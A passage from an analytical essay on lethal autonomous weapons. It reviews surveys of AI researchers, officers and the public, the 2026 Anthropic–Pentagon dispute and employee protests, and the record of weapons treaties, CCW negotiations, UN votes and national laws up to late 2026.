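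Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They emailed 3,030 researchers in autumn 2019, and 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions. Each respondent rated whether other researchers in their country should do each of two kinds of military work, chosen at random from three.

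| Military work | Strongly opposed | Average answer, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support) |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | −1.3 |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 20% | −0.3 |
| Logistics | 6% | 0.5 |

Opponents then said what they would do if their own organisation took on the work. For lethal autonomous weapons, 75% of opponents said they would avoid the project and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. Those who would resign or threaten to made up 31% of all respondents, so about 74% of respondents must have opposed the work and about 26% did not.

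If 26% of the 10,000 engineers in the earlier hiring example had no objection, the programme could choose from 2,600 people for its 300 posts. If, as before, half of them could get a security clearance and 30% of those would change jobs in a given year, 390 would be left. Some of the 26% were probably neutral and wouldn't want the job, but a quarter of the opponents didn't say they would avoid such work.

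The 83% who didn't complete the survey may think differently. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, and academics risk little by promising to resign over a weapons contract because their university will probably never sign one.

A survey of people in industry found less hostility to the military, though its questions were about milder work. Aiken, Kagan and Page of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies for *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine"?* (2020) and got 160 replies, a response rate of 4%. Of those who answered the question, 38% felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects and less than a quarter felt negative.

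Each respondent also read about one of several hypothetical contracts. Of those offered a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% would work on it. For augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers, the share was 42%, but that is eight of 19 people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to two thirds. Fewer would probably agree to work on a weapon that, unlike a headset, chooses whom to attack.

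Aiken and colleagues asked what would make people more willing to do Pentagon work. Among those who already felt positive about it, 40% chose a greater threat from foreign adversaries, compared with only 9% of those who felt negative. This suggests that a crisis would mostly encourage people who were already willing. Bethe's change of mind about the hydrogen bomb suggests that a crisis can also move people who were opposed, and he was reacting to a real war, while these people were answering a survey in peacetime.

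ExecutiveGov (2022) reported on a third survey, in which RAND questioned 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. At least a third of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, but nearly 90% of all participants thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. All three surveys took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and opinions may have changed a lot since then.

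### What employees did in 2026

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave engineers a chance to act on views like these. The letter from Google and OpenAI employees, "We Will Not Be Divided", kept gaining signatures after the first 200. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, almost 400 from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported nearly 1,000. That is about a quarter of the number who signed the 2018 petition at Google, and well under 1% of the two companies' staff.

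The share was presumably higher among the people who build the models, and their views matter most here. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits as Anthropic's. *Google Employees Say They Do Not Want to Fill the Gap* reports that more than 600 people at Google, including some vice presidents, asked the chief executive to refuse classified work for the Pentagon. Google signed a new contract with the Pentagon anyway.

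In the 2019 survey, 31% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to, but very few people are known to have resigned. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI since November 2024, left over its Pentagon agreement and objected to "lethal autonomy without human authorization". Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had lost "at least one" employee over the controversy.

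The comparison is somewhat unfair. OpenAI hadn't announced plans to build a weapon, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that week that it would not allow its models in autonomous weapons, according to Hvylya, citing The Atlantic. An engineer who would resign over a weapon could have believed him and stayed. Private threats to resign also rarely become public. Some of the strongest objectors may never have joined a company that might work for the military, since some professionals in the Georgetown survey said worries about the Pentagon had affected where they chose to work. Even so, the gap is so wide that many of the researchers in 2019 probably overestimated what they would do.

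A weapons programme could easily do without the 31% who would resign, but an AI company that lost 31% of its researchers to competitors would be in serious trouble. Its managers therefore have good reason to give in if they believe the threat to resign, though they have less reason to believe it after 2026.

### Officers' trust in autonomous weapons

American soldiers may be warier of autonomous weapons than civilians. The political scientist Charli Carpenter (2013) surveyed Americans and found that military personnel, veterans and people with family in the military opposed the weapons more strongly than the general public did, and that active-duty troops opposed them most.

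In a later study, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) asked officers to imagine a war against an enemy nearly as strong as the United States and to each rate nine versions of an AI-enabled weapon. Overall, the officers doubted the merits of fighting alongside such machines, and their trust depended on the machines' technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) found similar results for AI that advises on strategy, in an experiment with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023.

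These results support the cheap-constraints argument, because they suggest that officers would trust a weapon more if someone had tested it and was overseeing it. But the evidence is thin. In the 2024 study, nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings, or about nine each, and nine ratings from one officer are much weaker evidence than ratings from nine different officers. Lushenko acknowledges in an article for the Modern War Institute that the sample does not represent the American military. The officers were also rating hypothetical weapons in peacetime, and an officer whose drones kept losing their radio links might care less about oversight.

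Officers also don't decide what the Pentagon buys. They can advise against a weapon or leave it unused, but they must obey a lawful order to use it. Their distrust will therefore have little effect unless senior leaders share it or ask about it.

### What the public thinks

Most respondents to international polls oppose lethal autonomous weapons. According to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019), opposition rose from 56% in January 2017 to 61% in late 2018. Two years later, Ipsos surveyed 20,505 adults in 28 countries and again found 61% opposed, with 21% in favour (*Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons*, 2021). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, commissioned the last two polls. Human Rights Watch (2021), which co-founded the campaign, noted that the latest sample was representative of the general population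 in only 18 of the 28 countries.

These majorities do not seem to have restrained governments much. In the 2018 poll, opposition was strongest in Turkey, at 78%, although a Turkish company makes the Kargu-2 drone. In South Korea 74% were opposed, in Russia 59% and in the United States 52%, but Amnesty International USA pointed out that all three governments had just declined to support treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that almost three quarters of people in ten European countries wanted their governments to work for a ban, but that none of the ten was then working for new international law.

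Opposition also looks weaker in a poll with a different question. In January 2026, 9,000 people in nine countries rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7, for *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). One was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". It was the lowest-rated use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom (3.89). A defence system sounds less threatening than a "lethal autonomous weapon", so this doesn't show that people have become more tolerant since 2021.

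Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who thought AI was good for society were more willing to accept the automatic system. This link was about four times as strong as the link between moral objections to such weapons and rejecting the system. A single survey can't establish that the first link is causal, but if it is, opposition could weaken as people find AI useful in everyday life, even if the weapons don't change.

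### Polls on the Pentagon dispute

Americans mostly sided with Anthropic. Two days before the Pentagon's deadline, Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults for ITIF, a technology-policy think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to rule out uses such as autonomous weapons, while 29% thought they must give the military full access. By 45% to 35%, respondents opposed using emergency laws to force a company to comply. Only 21% favoured deploying AI-controlled weapons, but another 49% supported research on them.

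Other pollsters got similar results in March. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. A poll of 2,200 adults for the advocacy group ARI (2026) found that three quarters supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. One of ARI's vice presidents had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

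The administration punished Anthropic despite public sympathy for the company. One reason may be that the administration's own supporters were divided. According to ITIF (2026), 44% of Republicans who knew about the dispute thought the penalty was necessary, while 39% called it overreach. The polls also don't show how much respondents cared about the dispute, and a voter can side with Anthropic in a survey but still choose a candidate because of food prices.

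The 49% who supported research but not deployment may restrain a government less than they would like. The Pentagon can develop a lethal autonomous weapon with their approval, and deploying it may then take only a change in software or policy that the public never hears about.

### What changes people's minds

The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016) tested whether Americans would still object to autonomous weapons after reading about their advantages. Among participants who were given no such information, 48% opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. Support was higher among those who read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. In a lecture reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that people's moral qualms "go away" if adversaries are already developing and deploying the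 weapons.

Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva (2016) that the experiment had described only advantages. None of the participants read about civilian deaths or malfunctioning robots. Horowitz replied that describing drawbacks would probably increase opposition, but that earlier surveys had already found most people opposed and he wanted to test how firm their views were. Both points are fair. The experiment shows what might happen if people heard only the government's case, which is more likely in a war than in a long public debate.

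Public support for autonomous weapons also depends on their reliability. *Algorithmic Aversion?* had 999 Americans choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for an attack on insurgents. Participants were generally averse to the autonomous drone, but support for it rose quickly if they were told it was even slightly less likely to misidentify a target. Telling them that military leaders would be responsible for mistakes made no clear difference. In a later experiment, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues found that information about the risk of errors had similar effects in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China.

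Not everyone would change their mind about autonomous weapons. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) found that many people's views on the weapons are moral convictions, while other people's views depend on outcomes, especially whether the weapons protect civilians. The second group roughly shares Anthropic's position, but they would have to rely on the government's claims about error rates, because militaries rarely publish detailed test results.

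News about rivals could change opinion sooner. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, almost the same split as in Horowitz's experiment nine years earlier. Opinion shifted when respondents considered that another country might be developing them. Russia has apparently already used drones that choose their own targets, so an American government could argue that rivals are building such weapons without exaggerating.

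*AI on the Battlefield?* found the same effect among 2,500 Americans, who became more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons after learning that rivals or allies were developing them. But competition from other countries did not affect their support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Someone who wants the United States to build these weapons because China is building them may still prefer a treaty that restrains both.

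## Treaties, votes and national laws

A treaty can do two things that no company can: restrain two rivals at once, and cover every supplier in both countries, including defence companies that have made no promises. But governments choose which treaties to join, and they give up a weapon more readily if they didn't much want it. Their record on older weapons suggests how much they might concede on lethal autonomous weapons.

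### Three older bans

| Weapon and year of the treaty | How useful it seemed | Could others detect a breach? | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Not very, to the United States; very, to the Soviet Union | Rarely, because nobody inspected laboratories | Israel and a few others |
| Lasers designed to blind people, 1995 | Somewhat, but other weapons did similar work | Injuries would reveal their use, but not what the laser was designed for | None of the five permanent members of the Security Council, though the United States joined only in 2009 |
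| Anti-personnel landmines, 1997 | Very, to a country with a long border to defend | Laid mines can be found; hidden stocks are much harder to find | The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas |

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the ban on blinding laser weapons, because governments agreed on it before any army had used such weapons widely. By May 2026, 111 countries had joined, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). They gave up little, because the ban does not cover the lasers armies used most, which measure distances or guide bombs, even if one blinds somebody by accident. A ban on autonomous weapons would be similarly easy to sign if it exempted the Phalanx and the Harpy.

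The ban on biological weapons failed more badly. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. In the repeated game between North and South, cheating was worthwhile if it went undiscovered for four years, and this programme survived much longer. Ken Alibek, one of its deputy heads, later wrote that he had been sure the Americans were cheating too. If his superiors agreed, the treaty failed partly because they did not trust the other side to cooperate, as happens in a stag hunt. Violations of a ban on autonomous weapons could be even harder to detect, because code is easier to hide than a factory.

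The landmine treaty shows that governments can ban a weapon without the largest military powers. After talks that required consensus produced only limits on mines, Canada invited willing countries to write a ban, and they finished in 14 months. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty may also have influenced countries outside it. The United States, which has not joined, is known to have used anti-personnel mines only once between the 1991 Gulf War and the early 2020s.

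In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. All five border Russia, which had never joined and was laying mines across Ukraine. They had accepted the ban while an invasion seemed unlikely and dropped it when going without mines began to look like a serious disadvantage. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, so the threat did not make leaving inevitable. Members can't legally withdraw during a war, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations instead, which several other members rejected as unlawful.

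A ban on lethal autonomous weapons would face the main problems in these cases, because the weapons are useful, as mines are, and breaches may be even harder to detect than the Soviet programme was.

### Talks that need everyone's consent

In November 2013 governments agreed to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that the laser ban is part of. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. They last adopted a new protocol, or add-on treaty, in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

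In 2021, after eight years of talks, the members agreed only to continue them (Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021)). The United States had just rejected a binding agreement and suggested a voluntary code of conduct (AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021)). In 2023 the members asked a group of experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. Also in 2023, the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a ban by 2026. They repeated the call in August 2026, when no ban was close (The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026)).

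The experts finished in September 2026 with a report that Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called "significantly watered down". According to 日本時事新聞, the report still says that states should keep these weapons under responsible human command, limit where and for how long they operate and what types of target they attack, and be able to stop them where feasible. States should also guard against operators trusting the machine too much. The Pentagon already requires limits on time and area, so the United States could accept much of this without changing its own rules.

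The ICRC complained that the experts had agreed on no prohibitions. It wants two, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The first might not have covered the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, which was reportedly searching for objects such as propane tanks. A person chose the petrol station but not the tank, so it is also unclear whether the drone meets the experts' definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, which leaves out attacks where a person decides the specific target and the timing.

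### 163 votes to 5

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so one country can't block a resolution. Its disarmament committee first voted on autonomous weapons in November 2023 and backed a resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against, and the United States voted in favour. The resolution did little more than express concern and request a report. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) reports that on 2 December 2024 the full assembly ordered informal talks in New York.

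On 29 October 2026 the committee called on the convention's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The number in favour had barely changed in three years, but the United States, which has the largest military budget, had gone from supporting to opposing. The United States, Russia and China, none of which voted in favour, account for roughly half of the world's military spending.

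A General Assembly vote creates no obligation, and many of the 163 countries could not build an advanced autonomous weapon soon. Fewer governments support firmer commitments. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted just over 70 that would accept the experts' draft as the basis for negotiations. Only about a dozen backed a plan to finish within a year. These counts cover different groups of countries and partly come from campaigners, so the drop from 163 to about a dozen is only a rough indication of how support falls as commitments become firmer.

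Commercial interests also help explain some votes. Project Ploughshares' *A first-ever resolution on autonomous weapons* linked Türkiye's abstention on the first resolution to its exports of drones and loitering munitions.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow the experts' report. They had three main proposals to consider.

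| | What to write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the committee | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| What the members agreed | An "instrument" of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

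Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority backed the Peruvian proposal early in the week, but its supporters then made one concession after another. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft still required the experts to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

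The experts will meet in March 2027, in August and September 2027, and again in 2028. They must then recommend, also by consensus, whether members should adopt their text as a binding protocol. The Swiss government called the outcome a "significant step forward", while ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both assessments are fair, since the experts will now write a whole text instead of only collecting its elements, but Russia or the United States can still stop it from becoming law.

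The consensus rule also makes it hard to tell how strongly some governments object. Once Russia had refused to negotiate, the United States didn't need to show whether it would have blocked a treaty by itself.

The US government gave its reasons in a working paper before the conference. It argued that governments could revise a non-binding document as the technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions could make attacks safer for civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The first point is reasonable, because suppliers now change drone software within weeks and even the laser ban took almost three years to come into force. But a rule that a person must approve attacks on people would not go out of date each time the software changed.

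The older American objection, as Breaking Defense (2023) summarised it, is a fear that a treaty would put countries that comply at a disadvantage to rivals that don't. David van Weel, then a NATO official, gave the example of an attack by a swarm of drones, which he thought nobody could stop without AI (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Countries Take Small Steps Toward Limiting Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). His example is a good reason to exempt defences against drones, as the companies' 2018 pledge did, but not to reject limits on weapons that target people.

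Supporters of a treaty have a way to start negotiations without consensus. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the UN must convene a negotiating conference if at least 65 members agree to a written proposal under Article 8 of the convention. Supporters might reach that number, since 98 states are at least open to a binding agreement. But the convention requires states to adopt a new protocol the same way they adopted the convention itself, which was by consensus, so Russia might be able to block the protocol at the conference.

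### A declaration that bound nobody

A separate series of summits on military AI, which the Netherlands began in 2023, produces only voluntary declarations. Hiebert describes their declining support in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The United States and China both endorsed the 2023 declaration in The Hague. More than 60 countries signed the next one in Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

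The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said there that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. That better explains why a government would break a voluntary declaration than why it would refuse to sign one. A government that expected to ignore the declaration could have signed it and gained goodwill. The refusals suggest either that officials think even voluntary promises create some pressure to comply, or that they no longer value the goodwill. The Trump administration's general dislike of international agreements probably also contributed to the American refusal, so that refusal does not reliably show how much the Pentagon wants autonomous weapons.

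The United States and China have agreed on one limit. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, though the agreement does not provide for inspections. The two countries give up little by accepting this limit, since both have missiles that could survive a first strike and neither needs software to order retaliation within seconds. The agreement is therefore consistent with the argument that states accept limits that sacrifice little military advantage.

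### Laws within one country

ICRC's *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) makes the case for law in its title. Unlike a company commitment, a national law applies to the armed forces and all their suppliers, and it stays in force when a company changes its managers or its policy. If a law prohibited the sale, preventing it would no longer depend on all three AI firms in the earlier example refusing, and no firm would lose business to a less careful competitor.

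No American law requires a person to approve each attack. Directive 3000.09 is only Pentagon policy, and Congress has mostly asked for reports and notice of waivers. Congress has been firmer about nuclear weapons. Under a defence law passed in December 2024, it is American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

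After the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. It would stop the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill people without human authorisation. A Senate committee also approved rules for autonomous weapons in its version of the annual defence bill, which has a better chance of becoming law because Congress passes one every year. Neither measure is law. A president can veto such limits, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto, so a government that wants these weapons has a large say in whether the limits become law.

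The European Union regulation that set up the European Defence Fund, worth about €8 billion from 2021 to 2027, bars grants for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes against people. Member states can still pay for such weapons from their own budgets. The EU's AI Act, which regulates most other uses of AI, exempts military systems.

National laws also leave the problem of rivals where it was, because each restrains only one side.

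### A treaty without the main military powers

Human Rights Watch wants willing states to leave the consensus talks and write their own treaty, as states did with landmines. Hiebert similarly argues that middle powers should agree on rules now and preserve them until the military powers see their value.

Such a treaty would turn voluntary promises into legal duties for every company in the member countries, and it would shrink the market for exporters. It might also make countries outside it more reluctant to use the weapons, as may have happened with mines. But their use would be harder to prove than the use of mines, which left evidence in the ground for decades, because a drone strike seldom shows whether an officer approved it. The countries that most fear an invasion would also have the strongest reasons to stay out, or to leave later, as Poland and Finland left the mine treaty.

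Timing is another difficulty, especially for companies that hope to delay a weapon until governments agree on limits. If the convention's members unexpectedly adopted a binding protocol in November 2028, and it took as long to come into force as the laser ban did, it would take effect in about September 2031. That is almost four years after the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start work. A refusal that delays a weapon by six months would cover only a small part of that gap, and the United States, Russia and China could still decline to join the protocol.
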